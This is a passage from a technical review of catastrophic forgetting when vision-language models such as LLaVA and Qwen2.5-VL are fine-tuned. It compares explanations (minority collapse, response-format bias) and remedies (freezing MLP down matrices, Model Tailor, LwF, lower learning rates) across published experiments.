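|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 epoch | CIFAR-100 | 34.5 → 47.3 | 44.9 → 45.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 epoch | miniImageNet | 14.1 → 34.9 | 28.4 → 27.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 epoch | CIFAR-10 | 56.7 → 64.5 | 68.1 → 71.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 epoch | miniImageNet | 14.1 → 33.9 | 28.4 → 28.9 |
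| MNIST, 3 epochs | CIFAR-10 | 56.7 → 9.3 | 68.1 → 80.9 |
| MNIST, 3 epochs | CIFAR-100 | 34.5 → 10.0 | 44.9 → 59.0 |
| MNIST, 3 epochs | miniImageNet | 14.1 → 6.1 | 28.4 → 49.3 |

With CLIP scoring, the early gains nearly vanish, so most of the improvement after one epoch probably came from giving answers that GPT-3.5 would accept rather than from better vision. Some of those answers were also vague. After three epochs of LoRA on CIFAR-10, LLaVA-7B scored 17.9% on miniImageNet with GPT-3.5 scoring but 6.8% with CLIP scoring. If it used only its ten training labels, it could have named at most ten of the 100 classes exactly, so GPT-3.5 must have accepted words like "dog" for particular breeds.

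After MNIST training, the model's answers still identified the object in 80.9% of CIFAR-10 pictures, more often than the base model's did. This reverses the earlier low scores, which Zhai and colleagues had taken as a sign that fine-tuning data should be diverse. The gain over the base model may only mean that short answers are easier for CLIP to match. Even so, the model could not have scored 80.9% on a ten-way test if it had stopped recognising airplanes and frogs.

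Some models did poorly even with CLIP scoring. After three epochs of LoRA on CIFAR-10, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 6.1%, compared with 44.9% for the base model. The fine-tuned model clearly still used the image, because its wrong answers made visual sense. On miniImageNet, it called French bulldogs dogs 94.6% of the time, and it called aircraft carriers ships (75.2%) or airplanes (24.8%). It answered "dog" for both French bulldogs and Tibetan mastiffs, so it is unknown whether it could still tell them apart. Comparing the probabilities it gave to the listed labels would have helped to settle this, as would a short retraining like the one Zheng and colleagues used on facts.

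### Does minority collapse explain it?

Zhai and colleagues explain the forgetting by minority collapse, an effect that Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, derived for classifiers trained on unbalanced data. The last layer of a classifier has a weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$, and the score of a class is the product of $w_k$ with the image's features. Suppose that some classes have $n_A$ examples each and others only $n_B$. For any two of the rarer classes $k$ and $k'$, the best solution satisfies

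$$w_k - w_{k'} \to 0 \quad \text{as} \quad \frac{n_A}{n_B} \to \infty$$

Two classes with the same weight vector get the same score for every image, so the classifier can't tell them apart. A class with no examples in the fine-tuning data makes the ratio infinite. Zhai and colleagues extend the argument to VLMs by treating each token in the vocabulary as a class.

They support it by training ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, on half the classes of a dataset and then on the other half. Accuracy on the first half quickly fell to zero. This is weaker support than it looks, because accuracy reaches zero as soon as some new class outscores the old ones on every old image, even if the classifier can still tell the old classes apart perfectly. The right test would let the classifier choose only among the old classes.

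They came closer to that test when they fine-tuned CLIP itself, including its encoder. CLIP chooses only among the labels of the dataset being tested, so it can't lose points by answering with a label from another dataset. After 15 epochs on MNIST, its accuracy fell from 95.4% to 9.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.1% to 1.0% on CIFAR-100, both roughly chance level. CLIP seems to have lost the ability to tell the classes apart, whatever the exact cause.

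The explanation fits LLaVA badly. In the projector-only runs, the weight vectors of the output tokens never changed, so they could not have converged. The theorem also describes the best possible solution, and one epoch of fine-tuning from a pretrained model may not come close to this solution. The theorem further assumes that the feature vector has at least as many dimensions as there are classes, but LLaVA-7B's has 4,096 dimensions and the classes are the roughly 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Finally, "airplane" is not an MNIST label, yet the model trained on MNIST produced the word when shown an airplane.

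The absence of old classes also can't fully explain forgetting in later VLMs. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2-VL-2B 200 image classes in ten groups of 20. Each new stage left out the earlier classes under both SFT and the RL method GRPO, but the model forgot less with GRPO. Forgetting fell when they rewarded only correct answers with a low KL divergence from the previous stage's model, and rose when they rewarded only those with a high divergence.

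Response bias is the better explanation for most of LLaVA's failures. It may not be harmless, though. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, show mathematically how learning a preferred wording can produce wrong answers. In their model, each of two possible answers has several wordings, and the score of a wording is the sum of a part for its meaning and a part for its style. The model outputs the wording with the highest score, so it chooses answer 1 over answer 0 when

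$$\Delta + \left(\max_{a \in A_1} s_a - \max_{a \in A_0} s_a\right) > 0$$

where $\Delta$ is the lead of answer 1 on meaning, $s_a$ is the style score of wording $a$, and $A_1$ and $A_0$ are the two sets of wordings. Suppose "no" is correct and leads by 0.2 on meaning. If training has given the favourite wording of "yes" a style score of 0.5 and that of "no" only 0.1, the model answers "yes".

Liang and colleagues prove that SFT on entirely correct answers can cause such errors on an earlier task, while an idealised form of RL causes none. The proof covers a linear classifier that starts with perfect accuracy and no preferred wording, and it requires the new examples to favour one wording more strongly for one answer than for the other. A VLM is far more complicated, but the result makes it harder to distinguish a habit of wording from a lost ability.

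### What the 2023 tests left out

Zhai and colleagues tested only classification, not reasoning, captioning or general question answering. They trained a version of LLaVA from July 2023. They scored it on a random fifth of the training images, so the scores on the target task don't measure how well it handled new images. They varied the length of training but report no comparison of learning rates. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, argue that simple changes to the training recipe are enough to avoid forgetting.

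### Model Tailor: putting most of the weights back

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Model Tailor*, moved from classification to captions and visual questions. They fine-tuned InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 on one new task each time, and then repaired the damage by returning about 90% of the trained weights to their original values:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = M \odot (\theta_{\text{tuned}} + C) + (1 - M) \odot \theta_{\text{base}}$$

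The mask $M$ is 1 for weights that keep their fine-tuned values and 0 for weights that are reset to their original values. Model Tailor chooses which to keep by combining two scores for each weight: how far it moved in training, and how much the loss on the new task would probably rise if it were reset. The correction $C$ then adjusts the kept weights to compensate for the reset ones.

The old-task figures below are averages over eight benchmarks. Captioning scores can exceed 100, so the InstructBLIP averages are not percentages.

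| Model and new task | Old tasks: base | Tuned | Repaired | New task: base | Tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, Flickr30k captions | 93.6 | 84.1 | 92.9 | 82.8 | 101.8 | 94.4 |
| InstructBLIP, GQA questions | 97.8 | 77.3 | 96.5 | 49.2 | 59.8 | 56.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Flickr30k captions | 65.5 | 54.7 | 60.2 | 3.5 | 77.1 | 75.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, OKVQA questions | 65.5 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 0.1 | 46.3 | 38.1 |

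(A second table in the paper gives the repaired GQA score as 54.0.)

According to the abstract, Model Tailor keeps about 99% of performance on old tasks and about 97% on the new one, but no row in the results tables shows both. InstructBLIP kept about 99% on old tasks but only about 93% of its tuned score on new ones. On Flickr30k, that meant losing nearly 40% of its gain from fine-tuning. LLaVA-1.5 kept 98% of its tuned score on Flickr30k but only 92% of its old-task average.

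LLaVA-1.5's starting scores are also suspicious. The base model scored 78.5% on VQAv2, a test of general questions about images, but 0.14% on OKVQA, which asks questions that need outside knowledge. Most likely, the scorer rejected the format of its answers. If so, much of the apparent new skill may have been a new answer format, as it was in CoIN.

The drop in old-task performance also depended on the training method. When Zhu, Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on Flickr30k with LoRA, its old-task average fell only to 63.5, but it also learned the new task less well, scoring 62.5. They used the same learning rate, 0.0002, for LoRA and for direct updates to 2.7 billion weights. Since LoRA usually needs a much higher rate, the direct updates may have been too large, which would exaggerate the loss that Model Tailor then reversed. On OKVQA, however, LoRA lowered old-task performance as much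 as direct training did. *Model-Dowser* (2026) reports that existing remedies for forgetting work poorly or inconsistently when fine-tuning reaches deeper layers of the language backbone.

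## Five skills taught one after another: which weights cause the loss

Model Tailor repairs a model after training by resetting most of its weights. A different group, Zhu and colleagues, whose counting model wrote "There are 2 photos in the photo," looked for weights they could train without causing the damage.

LLaVA-OneVision, an open VLM with a 7-billion-parameter language backbone, learned five skills one after another: recognising bird species, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in photographs, and telling the time from analogue clocks. Training made a single pass over each dataset, with no examples of earlier skills mixed in. After each stage, the model was tested on eight held-out benchmarks: AI2D, MMStar and ScienceQA; SeedBench and RealWorldQA, which ask about general images and everyday scenes; and ChartQA, DocVQA and InfoVQA, which ask about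 charts, scanned documents and infographics.

Zhu and colleagues ran the series in three orders. The default order was birds, counting, medical questions, text, and clocks. Another ended with counting, and the third ended with counting and then birds. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the language backbone and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the vision encoder and projector.

### Results by component

These are averages over the three orders, in percentage points. The gain is the difference between the model's score on each skill just after training and the base model's score. The next column gives the change in scores on earlier skills from just after the model learned them to the end of the series. The last column gives the difference between the held-out average at the end and the base model's 76.4%.

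| Weights trained | Gain on new skills | Change on earlier skills | Change on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 | −25.9 | −27.4 |
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −12.7 | −10.8 |
| Projector | +2.3 | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| Language backbone | +31.8 | −23.5 | −23.3 |
| MLP: gate, up and down | +31.1 | −19.5 | −15.7 |
| MLP: gate and up only | +30.5 | −4.2 | −2.1 |
| Attention: $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_O$ | +24.9 | −2.3 | −0.6 |
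| Attention without $W_O$ | +14.9 | −0.5 | +0.2 |

Freezing the MLP's down matrix cut the drop in held-out performance from 15.7 points to 2.1 and barely reduced learning. Most of the damage from training the MLP therefore seems to come from changing what its detectors write to the residual stream, rather than what they detect.

The number of trained weights explains the loss poorly. Training the gate and up projections (3.8 billion weights) lowered performance on other tasks by 2.1 points, while training the vision encoder (about 0.4 billion) lowered it by 10.8 points.

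It is less clear why training attention does so little harm, because $W_O$ also writes to the residual stream. Training it raised the gain on new skills by 10 points and lowered the held-out average by only 0.8. $W_O$ has about a fifth as many weights as the down matrix and can only write mixtures of values drawn from the context, and either difference may matter.

Training attention may also do more harm when other weights are trained with it. The losses from training attention and the MLP separately add up to 16.3 points, but training the whole backbone caused a loss of 23.3 points. When Zhu and colleagues trained attention together with the gate and up matrices, held-out scores changed little, so the extra loss probably depends on also training the down matrix or other weights in the backbone.

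The order of the skills also has a large effect, which the averages hide. In the default order, full training ended only 10.9 points below the base model. The average change over three orders was −27.4 points, so the loss in the other two must have averaged about 36 points. In both of those orders, counting comes last or second to last, whereas in the default order three more skills follow it.

### Other models and other groups

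Zhu and colleagues repeated the default order on LLaVA-NeXT, with an 8-billion-parameter backbone, and on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. A fair comparison therefore uses LLaVA-OneVision's results from that order alone. These are the changes in the held-out average at the end of the series:

| Weights trained | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −10.9 | −32.0 | −17.5 |
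| Language backbone | −9.5 | −35.9 | −24.6 |
| MLP: gate, up and down | −3.6 | −16.3 | −10.9 |
| MLP: gate and up only | −0.2 | −8.7 | −4.6 |
| Attention | +0.1 | −7.7 | +0.6 |

The ranking is much the same in all three models, but the effects differ a lot in size. On LLaVA-NeXT, even training only attention caused a loss of 7.7 points, so it reduces the loss but doesn't always remove it. Qwen2.5-VL gained less from the series, between 16.1 and 17.7 points when some or all of the backbone was trainable, partly because it started from higher scores.

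Some of the Qwen runs look unreliable. They used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, four times the rate for the other two backbones, though with batches twice as large. Counting accuracy fell after training on counting, from 58.6% to between 47.0% and 53.4%, whichever part of the backbone Zhu and colleagues trained. Better settings might also have produced smaller losses on other tasks. The run that trained only Qwen's encoder and projector reached 92.3% on birds, but after the next stage every score was within about a point of the base model's, and the bird score matched it exactly at 81.4%. This may be due to a fault in the run or its evaluation, so I would put little weight on the result.

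Another group, Liao, Lv and colleagues (2026), found the same contrast between MLP and attention in LLaVA-1.5. In *AWARe*, they trained the model on IconQA, a set of questions about abstract diagrams, and tested it on four older tasks, on which the base model averaged 61.1%. Training the MLP blocks lowered scores on the older tasks to below 30%. Their method instead trains the query, key and value matrices and the projector. It first runs a few hundred questions through the model, finds the 30% of outputs from these matrices that respond most strongly, and freezes the weights that produce them. With this method, the average on the older tasks was 60.1%.

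But when Liao and colleagues chose the frozen 30% at random, the average fell to 49.9%. Freezing just the most active 1% kept it at 58.4%. This suggests that training attention can lower performance considerably in some models, and that a small share of its outputs may cause much of the loss.

Experiments on small text models provide further counter-evidence. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found that freezing attention during training on KoAlpaca, a Korean instruction set, reduced forgetting by 42.7% in a 410-million-parameter model and by 30.2% in a 1.4-billion-parameter model, without measurably reducing learning. The experiment did not control for the number of frozen weights, so it cannot show whether attention itself was responsible.

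Attention training also has trouble with new knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, whose team includes two of the people behind the five-skill experiments, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter text model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. These were its accuracies afterwards:

| Weights trained | New facts | Known facts in the training set | Known facts left out of it |
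|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| MLP | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |

The attention-only model learned how to answer the questions and kept the old facts, but it learned almost none of the new ones. This fits the VLM results for LLaVA-OneVision. When it trained on medical questions alone, attention training gained 14.4 points and MLP training gained 26.5. On birds the gains were much closer, at 31.8 and 36.4. Medical answers may depend more on facts the model hasn't seen before.

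### Does a small dataset do more damage?

Zhu and colleagues also trained LLaVA-OneVision on each skill separately, starting from the base model every time, so we can compare the size of each dataset with the loss it causes. All figures except those in the last column are for training the whole model.

| Skill | Examples | Form of answer | Gain on skill | Held-out change | Held-out change, attention only |
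|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 5,994 | Option letter | +37.0 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Clocks | 11,520 | Time, such as 3:45 | +79.8 | −5.4 | −0.1 |
| Medical | 19,654 | Yes, no or a medical term | +27.4 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Text | 34,602 | Words in the picture | +3.4 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| Counting | 36,140 | Number | +19.0 | −9.0 | −0.2 |

Dataset size does not explain the loss. Training on the smallest set caused no loss and training on the largest caused a loss of 9.0 points, but the text set is nearly as large as the counting set and caused a loss of only 0.7 points. With 32 examples per update, the text and counting sets produce about 1,080 and 1,130 updates.

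The form of the answers fits the results better. Zhu and colleagues turned bird recognition into a multiple-choice test with 32 options, each identified by a letter that the model had to give as its answer. AI2D, MMStar, ScienceQA and SeedBench also require a letter, so a habit of answering with letters doesn't hurt a model's scores on them. Clock times are almost never the right answer on a held-out benchmark, and bare numbers are right only on some benchmarks.

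The bird set did harm some models. Full training on it lowered Qwen2.5-VL's held-out average from 77.9% to 70.0%. Its losses mostly depended on the answer form. ScienceQA, which asks for letters, rose by a point, while DocVQA, which needs words or numbers from a document, fell by 17 points. LLaVA-NeXT's average fell by 10.9 points, and its losses followed the answer form less closely. Its score on AI2D fell from 71.6% to 54.0%, even though AI2D also asks for letters.

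Each model trained on each example only once, so it had little opportunity to memorise. These runs therefore can't show the effect of training on a small set for many epochs.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, offer a theory of why the form of the answers matters. They separate two kinds of forgetting in text models. In a collision, a few training tokens that the model found very improbable push hard against what it currently predicts. They measure the push by the token's "energy":

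$$E = 1 - 2\,p(y) + \sum_v p(v)^2$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability the model gives to the training answer, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 and the training answer "7" only 0.01, the energy is about 1.8. If it already gives "7" a probability of 0.9, the energy is about 0.01. In erosion, by contrast, many weak conflicts add up over training and slowly move the model towards other ways of continuing a text. Leaving out the tokens with extreme energy reduces collisions. Ren and colleagues found that separating the response format of the new examples from that of the old behaviour helps against erosion, and the model still learns the new task. A large set of near-identical counting answers seems likely to cause erosion.

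### Measuring the habit of saying numbers

Zhu and colleagues report that they first noticed that attention training did little harm and that lost scores sometimes recovered. They guessed that both had a common cause, which was that training on a narrow task might work partly by making that task's usual kind of answer more likely whatever the request. They therefore predicted that counting training would make numbers more likely even where nobody had asked for one, and that freezing the down matrix would reduce the loss of performance on other tasks. Because they made these predictions before running the experiments, the gate-and-up result supports their explanation more strongly than it would if they had fitted the explanation afterwards.

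To test the first prediction, they measured what they call numeric-token bias (NTB):

1. They took 100 images from LCS-558K, a set of captioned pictures, and used the same 100 throughout.
2. The model wrote a caption for each image, always choosing its most probable next token.
3. At every position in the caption, they looked up the probabilities of 38 number tokens (the digits and words such as "three" and "Twenty") and kept the highest.
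4. They averaged these values over the positions in a caption, and then over the 100 images.

As a formula,

$$\text{NTB} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{k=1}^{n_i} m_{ik}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens in the caption for image $i$, and $m_{ik}$ is the highest probability that the model gives to any number token at position $k$ of that caption. Suppose a caption has eight tokens, the model gives "2" a probability of 0.96 at one position, and numbers have almost no chance elsewhere. The caption's score is then 0.96 / 8 = 0.12. Even a model that puts a number in every caption can therefore have a fairly low NTB.

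Zhu and colleagues computed the bias at several points during counting training, for five ways of training LLaVA-OneVision. It rose sharply when they trained the MLP or the whole backbone and stayed near the base model's level when they trained only attention. Across all the checkpoints, the Spearman correlation between the bias and the average held-out score was −0.84. (Spearman's measure compares rankings, and −1 would mean that the model with the higher bias always had the lower score.)

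The correlation is strong, but several of the checkpoints come from the same training run, and both quantities change during training. Almost anything that grows with training would also correlate with the loss. The bias also depends on caption length, since a caption with one number scores higher if it is shorter. It covers only numbers, and there is no similar measurement for clock times, although clock training caused a 5.4-point loss. A more direct test would raise or lower the model's bias toward numbers without changing anything else, and then run the held-out benchmarks.

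Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, tried something like this with text models. For 14 pairs of base and further-trained models, Yang added a fixed bonus or penalty to each of 4,096 common tokens, chosen to undo as much as possible of the model's loss in predicting ordinary web text. This recovered less than 10% of the loss in every pair. When Yang also adjusted the confidence of the predictions, the best result rose to 36%, but the combined correction recovered only about 1% in models further trained in mathematics. These recoveries don't identify the cause, because the combined correction also undid 29% of the loss in a simulated model that Yang had damaged at random.

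So forgetting in general involves more than a fixed preference for some tokens. This doesn't refute the explanation for the counting models, because Yang studied broad training and web text. Also, a habit such as turning any request into a statement about how many objects there are depends on context, so a fixed penalty on number tokens wouldn't remove it.

### Scores that come back

In the default order, full training on counting lowered LLaVA-OneVision's held-out average from 76.5% to 62.7%. The average rose to 73.9% after training on the next dataset, which contained only medical questions. Questions about medical images are unlikely to have retaught the model to read charts and science diagrams, so most of that ability probably survived the counting stage.

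The numeric-token bias rose and fell with the performance loss, and the captions changed accordingly. The base model described one picture as "A pair of knitted boots with orange soles." After MLP training on counting, the caption became "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange," and after medical training it was "Knit boots with white and orange trim." The model could still recognise the boots and their colours at each stage. Scores also rebounded during the bird stage in the training order that ends with counting and birds.

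The results for single benchmarks in Qwen2.5-VL are even more informative, though Zhu and colleagues put little emphasis on them. In this run they trained the whole language backbone. The table gives the score, in per cent, after each stage of the default order.

| Test | Form of answer | Base | Birds | Counting | Medical | Text | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Letter | 76.7 | 77.6 | 0.0 | 39.5 | 69.9 | 59.3 |
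| SeedBench | Letter | 74.1 | 71.7 | 0.0 | 21.9 | 61.8 | 51.8 |
| Birds | Letter | 81.4 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 67.6 | 91.5 |
| ChartQA | Number or short text | 83.2 | 41.9 | 49.1 | 67.0 | 65.1 | 68.2 |
| DocVQA | Short text | 94.4 | 49.6 | 23.4 | 76.3 | 89.9 | 65.8 |

After training on the bird task, which uses option letters, the model's multiple-choice scores barely changed, while its ChartQA and DocVQA scores fell by more than 40 points. After training on counting, it scored zero on every multiple-choice test in the table. Guessing would have scored far higher, so the model had almost certainly stopped answering with letters. Its score on ChartQA, where many answers are numbers, rose by 7 points.

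Accuracy on birds fell from 93.8% to zero, then recovered to 91.5% without further training on bird pictures. Training on pictures of clocks can't teach a model to distinguish 200 bird species, so the model had kept that knowledge and had only stopped giving it in the right form.

A simple switch from letters to numbers can't explain everything in the run that trained only Qwen's MLP, because after counting, the ChartQA score also fell to zero and bird accuracy stayed at 83.5%. But the held-out average recovered even more abruptly in this run, from 7.4% after counting to 74.0% after the medical questions.

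The experiments support a weaker claim than the team's statement, as reported by VentureBeat, that catastrophic forgetting "isn't true memory loss". After medical training, LLaVA-OneVision's average was still 2.5 points below the base model's. In the run shown in the table, Qwen's average started at 77.9% and never recovered above 67.6%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the medical dataset introduced its own bias, which would be enough to explain the gaps, but real memory loss would explain them too.

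The factual-recall model of Palit and colleagues, in which a shared shift hid some old facts while others were slowly lost, also suggests how hidden facts can return. A normalisation layer keeps each vector at a fixed length, so the shift leaves less room for the part that identifies a particular fact. This helps with new facts at first, because the parts that identify them still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift interferes with them too, and training removes it. The model can then recall many of the old facts again. This recovery came from more training on the same data, whereas Zhu and colleagues moved on to a different task, so the mechanism may differ.

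Kaplan and colleagues found more direct evidence that fine-tuning can damage knowledge itself. They taught a text model invented facts about places, such as which country a made-up city is in. When the invented names looked like real cities, the model began to give wrong answers about real cities. When the names were random codes, it forgot almost nothing, even with a million new facts. This difference suggests that the new facts interfered with stored facts about similar names, because a habit of answering in a certain way would have done about the same harm in both cases.

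Counting a VLM's most probable listed option as its answer on multiple-choice tests would help separate the two explanations. If this scoring raised Qwen's ScienceQA score after it was taught counting from zero to nearly 77%, real loss would explain little of the drop. Zhu and colleagues did not run this test.

### Which layers change the predictions

Zhu and colleagues also looked for the depth at which the change happens. For every layer of LLaVA-OneVision's backbone, they recorded what attention and the MLP added to the residual stream before and after training on counting. They then multiplied the difference by the final output matrix $U$, which converts the stream into scores for tokens:

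$$\Delta z^{(l)} = U^{\top}\left(f^{(l)}_{\text{tuned}} - f^{(l)}_{\text{base}}\right)$$

This is the version for the MLP output $f$ of layer $l$. The attention version has the same form. The length of $\Delta z^{(l)}$ measures how far that layer's change moves the token scores.

In the later layers, the MLP often contributed more than twice as much as attention. Most of the change came from the last four or five of the 28 layers, with the largest share from the last two. The late changes were much smaller when the down matrix was frozen.

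This measure may not show where the damage started, because a late layer's output can change when its input changes, even if its own weights stay the same. The measure also counts every change in the scores, including harmless ones.

When only the first 23 layers were trained in the default skill order and the last five were frozen, the model learned the new skills about as well as with the whole backbone trainable, and sometimes better. The sharp drop after counting largely disappeared. Training only the last five layers produced little learning and little forgetting.

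This supports the idea that the late layers pass the bias on to the output. The evidence would be stronger with a control that froze five early or middle layers, since freezing any five reduces the trainable part of the backbone by about 18%. Training only the last five layers also did little harm. The large loss seems to occur only when earlier layers learn the task and late layers can adapt to its answers.

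### Comparison with other remedies

Choosing which weights to train is one way to limit the loss. Zhu and colleagues compared this approach with four established methods, each applied to the MLP of LLaVA-OneVision.

**Learning without Forgetting (LwF)** keeps a frozen copy of the model from before the current stage and penalises the new model for moving away from its predictions:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}\left(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}\right)$$

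LwF computes the KL divergence on the new task's examples, so it needs no data from earlier tasks. Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and softened both sets of probabilities with a temperature of 2.

**WiSE-FT** averages the weights of the base model and the fine-tuned one after training:

$$W = (1-\beta)\,W_{\text{base}} + \beta\,W_{\text{tuned}}$$

They tried five values of $\beta$ and reported 0.3, which had the best balance of learning and forgetting.

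**Mixture of experts (MoE)** adds a trainable copy of every MLP next to the frozen original, and a small gating network sets how much each contributes. **LoRA** trains its usual low-rank additions, which were merged into the weights after each stage.

The table gives average scores after the default order, in per cent, and the training speed on four H100 GPUs.

| Method | Five new skills | Held-out tasks | Examples per second |
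|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.9 | 76.4 | |
| MLP, no remedy | 72.0 | 72.8 | 1.44 |
| MLP with LwF | 71.0 | 75.9 | 0.81 |
| MLP with WiSE-FT | 70.3 | 75.9 | |
| MoE | 69.8 | 75.4 | 0.44 |
| LoRA on the MLP | 60.8 | 72.2 | 1.27 |
| Gate and up only | 73.4 | 76.2 | 1.45 |
| Attention only | 66.6 | 76.5 | 1.46 |

Training gate and up gave the best result on the new skills and nearly the best on the held-out tasks. It also needs no second model and no extra settings. But its lead over LwF and WiSE-FT on the held-out tasks is only 0.3 points, which is too small to mean much from a single run. LwF's main disadvantage is speed, since every example must also pass through the old model. Zhu and colleagues also tried replaying examples from earlier skills, which was less effective than LwF.

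LoRA did badly on both counts. It reached only 33.7% on clocks, compared with 74.0% for ordinary MLP training, and it lost 4.2 points on held-out tasks. The only learning rate Zhu and colleagues list for the backbone is 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is probably too low for LoRA. If they used this rate for LoRA too, the comparison understates what LoRA can learn. A higher rate might also have increased the loss on held-out tasks.

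LwF looks more useful when a model has to learn new facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' text model, a version of LwF reduced the loss on old facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Their frozen copy had already trained for one epoch on known facts, so it had the right answer format before training on the new facts began.

All the VLM results in this comparison come from the default order, which caused the least forgetting of the three. Ordinary MLP training lowered performance by only 3.6 points in that order, compared with an average of about 22 in the other two. It is not yet known whether LwF, WiSE-FT or MoE would work as well when counting is taught last.

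## ImageNet questions and the learning rate: when the loss can be avoided

Freezing the right weights limited the loss in the five-skill experiments, but Li and colleagues argue that most people don't need to choose which weights to freeze. They found that lowering the learning rate or using LoRA removed nearly all of the loss on most of their held-out tests, while barely reducing performance on the target task. They conclude that forgetting is "generally not a concern" when people fine-tune VLMs, though their results include one clear exception.

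### Sorting the tests by image and question

Li and colleagues turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into four-option questions about the class of each image. To make the questions hard, they used CLIP to find the five wrong labels that best matched each image, then picked three of them at random as the wrong options. They instructed the model to answer with a single letter. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the questions for one epoch, about 80,000 steps of 16 examples each, or roughly 1.28 million images.

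They then sorted their tests by whether the images and the questions resembled those in the training data:

| | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar question** | ImageNet, ImageNetV2 | Flowers102, Caltech101, Stanford Cars |
| **New questions** | ImageWikiQA | MMMU, VMCBench |

In every test in the top row, the model has to name the class of the image. ImageWikiQA uses ImageNet pictures, but its questions are about facts, such as where an animal lives or what a tool is for. VMCBench, like MMMU, has multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The 2023 tests by Zhai and colleagues mostly belong in the top right cell, because LLaVA had to name the objects in other datasets.

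### A tenfold change in the learning rate

These are the results for different ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The last column gives the change in the average score on MMMU and VMCBench, which started at 61.8%.

| Weights trained | Learning rate | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Change on new images and questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 80.11 | |
| Language backbone | 10⁻⁵ | 91.56 | −33.64 |
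| Language backbone | 10⁻⁶ | 91.37 | −1.51 |
| Language backbone, LoRA | 10⁻⁴ | 91.08 | −2.97 |
| Vision encoder | 10⁻⁵ | 91.08 | −2.76 |
| Vision encoder | 10⁻⁶ | 90.96 | +0.49 |
| Projector | 10⁻⁵ | 89.68 | −0.26 |
| Projector | 10⁻⁶ | 86.86 | +0.05 |

At the higher rate, training the backbone lowered the average to 28.2%, not far above chance. At a tenth of that rate, the model kept nearly all of its earlier performance and lost only 0.19 points on ImageNet. Both runs used the same data, batch size and number of steps, so the learning rate almost certainly caused the difference. A rate of 10⁻⁵ isn't extreme, since Zhu and colleagues used twice that in their Qwen runs.

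The lower rate also worked in other settings. Here Li and colleagues always trained the backbone at 10⁻⁶:

| Model | Training data | Target accuracy (%) | MMMU and VMCBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ImageNet | 83.20 → 92.66 | 62.57 → 62.62 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ImageNet | 65.53 → 91.43 | 41.45 → 37.73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Microscopy | 18.15 → 84.34 | 61.82 → 61.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Surgery | 25.61 → 51.33 | 61.82 → 61.56 |

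In the microscopy questions, the model had to identify the type of a white blood cell, and in the surgery questions, the instrument in a video frame. Each question had six options. The base model's accuracy on the cell questions was close to chance, so it learned a new skill from them and lost less than a point on other tasks. LLaVA-1.5, however, lost 3.7 points.

All these tests require an option letter as the answer, as the training questions do. Li and colleagues chose this so that formatting errors wouldn't distort the scores. But such tests can't detect a tendency to answer with letters when the question calls for something else. In Zhu and colleagues' bird training, that tendency showed up only on ChartQA and DocVQA. Li and colleagues did not test captioning or chart reading with free-form answers, so their results can't rule out this kind of loss at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

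A rough calculation also suggests that the low learning rate isn't the whole explanation. With the usual optimisers, one step moves a weight by about the learning rate at most. Over the ImageNet run's 80,000 steps at 10⁻⁶, a weight could move by up to 0.08. In the run that trained LLaVA-OneVision to count, which had about 1,130 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶, the limit was about 0.006. Yet the counting run lowered held-out scores by 9.0 points, against 1.5 for the ImageNet run. The models and tests differ, and steps in opposite directions cancel out, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that training on letter answers did little harm because the held-out tests also required letter answers.

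### Why smaller steps preserve more

A lower learning rate might preserve old abilities only because the model learns less from the new data. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested this by comparing runs that had reached the same training loss. They fine-tuned four text models, each with about a billion parameters, on dialogues at several learning rates. At the same loss, the models trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability.

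The internal vectors of those models had also changed more. Rofin and colleagues found the $k$ main directions in which the residual stream varies, before and after fine-tuning, and measured the average angle between the two sets:

$$\text{MPA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\arccos\,\sigma_i\!\left(Q_{\text{base}}\,Q_{\text{tuned}}^{\top}\right)$$

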